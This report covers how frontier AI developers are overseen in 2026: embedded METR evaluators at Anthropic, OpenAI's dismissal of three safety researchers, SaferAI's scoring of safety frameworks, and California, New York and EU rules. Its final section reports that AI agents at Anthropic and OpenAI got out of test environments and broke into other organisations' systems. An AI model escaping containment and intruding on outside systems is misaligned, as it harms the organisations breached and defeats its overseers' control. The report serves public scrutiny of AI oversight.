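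Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic made closer access for independent evaluators a standing arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings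 be redacted.

Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

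Under Anthropic's safety framework, external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone who works there. These rules do not mention friendships, past relationships or shared offices.

Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop Anthropic, but the claim that METR is too dependent to be useful is less convincing. METR has twice published conclusions that were awkward for the company. It rejected the reasoning in the February Risk Report, and in November it wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had recorded as not crossed. Publishing such conclusions can embarrass a company, but an evaluator can do so only if the company allows it.

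*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that relying on evaluators is also a problem because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. An accountant can audit a company's books against agreed standards, but an AI evaluator has to decide what good evidence looks like. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can dispute it and develop better standards.

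The November assessment supports her argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. More experts might have reached a better answer, or shown that no confident answer was possible. Anthropic could still reasonably withhold details of its training methods, but Cotra's point makes it more important for the company to explain why it cannot release the measurements alone.

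Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, then asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of the full assessment on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

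Byrne's second request largely addresses Anthropic's stated objection that publication could help competitors. The material could still leak, but Anthropic had already trusted METR with it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will have shown the evidence to a nonprofit it invited in but not to an elected legislature.

Governments also often need a company's consent to test its models. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

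### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

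The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

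Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's work may have required contact with METR, and he may still have shared something OpenAI had not authorised. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what he shared and what the company's rules allowed. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Such caution makes outside evaluation less useful, because interviews can reveal problems that a company's documents leave out.

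California's law protects some safety employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so reports to them may not be protected.

Anthropic promises in its framework not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The promise would let a former employee criticise the company, but it does not permit anyone to share confidential evidence.

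### How much the frameworks promise

Even with full access, an evaluator can check a company against its framework only where the framework is specific. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, measured this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

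Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The gap between the typical framework and the best existing practice varied by area.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

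The gap is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, although other industries have appointed risk officers and run internal audits for decades. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, but Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers concluded that the frameworks might be better suited to helping companies develop their own practices than to holding them to account.

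The researchers scored only written commitments, so these percentages do not measure how safe a company is. The researchers also gave credit for including a commitment without fully assessing its quality, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced or revised the texts SaferAI scored. The study is still strong evidence that most frameworks gave regulators little they could enforce.

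### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can therefore learn about some dangers that the public cannot see.

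The law allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the redactions and their reasons as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full versions for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the published and full versions.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The SaferAI researchers point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because precise promises expose a company to more legal risk.

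New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor secured amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they promise in their frameworks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The AI Office can see more than the public. OpenAI, for example, describes its published *Frontier Governance Framework* as a summary of the document it prepares under the code.

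Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply either way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

| Rules | Main duty | Enforcement | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, and justify material changes | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
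| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | Voluntary | None |

The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million, or 3% of that turnover. The same company could easily afford a $1 million fine in California, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

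Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Cotra's worry about auditing without agreed standards therefore applies at least to the auditors' first weeks of work.

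### Legal duties in separate documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate their legal duties from their best-known frameworks. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy may meet some legal requirements, but that the company will address any others in separate documents.

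OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is stricter than its voluntary one in some respects. If OpenAI materially changes the legal document, it must publish a justification within 30 days and show the change to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it must draw up a plan to fix this.

But several of OpenAI's most important promises appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*. These include the duty to halt development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist, and the four conditions for lowering safeguards because of a rival. The clause disputed in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, which covers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, also has no direct equivalent in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Midas Project made its accusation in February 2026, three months before OpenAI published that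 framework. In a similar dispute now, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 requires it to follow only the framework it designated for the purpose.

Even the legal document leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it may release a model once it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It "may" consult outside experts but does not promise to.

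Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate. Legal definitions differ from the companies' own, and a company might make fewer ambitious promises if a regulator could fine it for missing any of them. This argument is good for research goals, such as Anthropic's plan to find unusual ways of protecting its models, but much weaker for a promise to stop, because people rely on such a promise most when a company would prefer to continue.

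Despite the separation, the law also covers some of what companies say about their voluntary frameworks. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that publicly claimed to be following its voluntary framework while knowingly ignoring it could therefore face a penalty. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", which a regulator could cite in arguing that both matter. But a company can avoid this problem by amending its voluntary framework before departing from it.

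### Whether anyone has been penalised

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a company for departing from its safety framework. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI has led to no announced penalty. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and only the attorney general can seek fines under it, so a watchdog group that finds a likely breach cannot bring the case itself.

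The European Commission may act first. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission could examine whether the two companies' safeguards were adequate under the AI Act, even if neither had broken its own framework. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission would have little power over models during pre-market testing.
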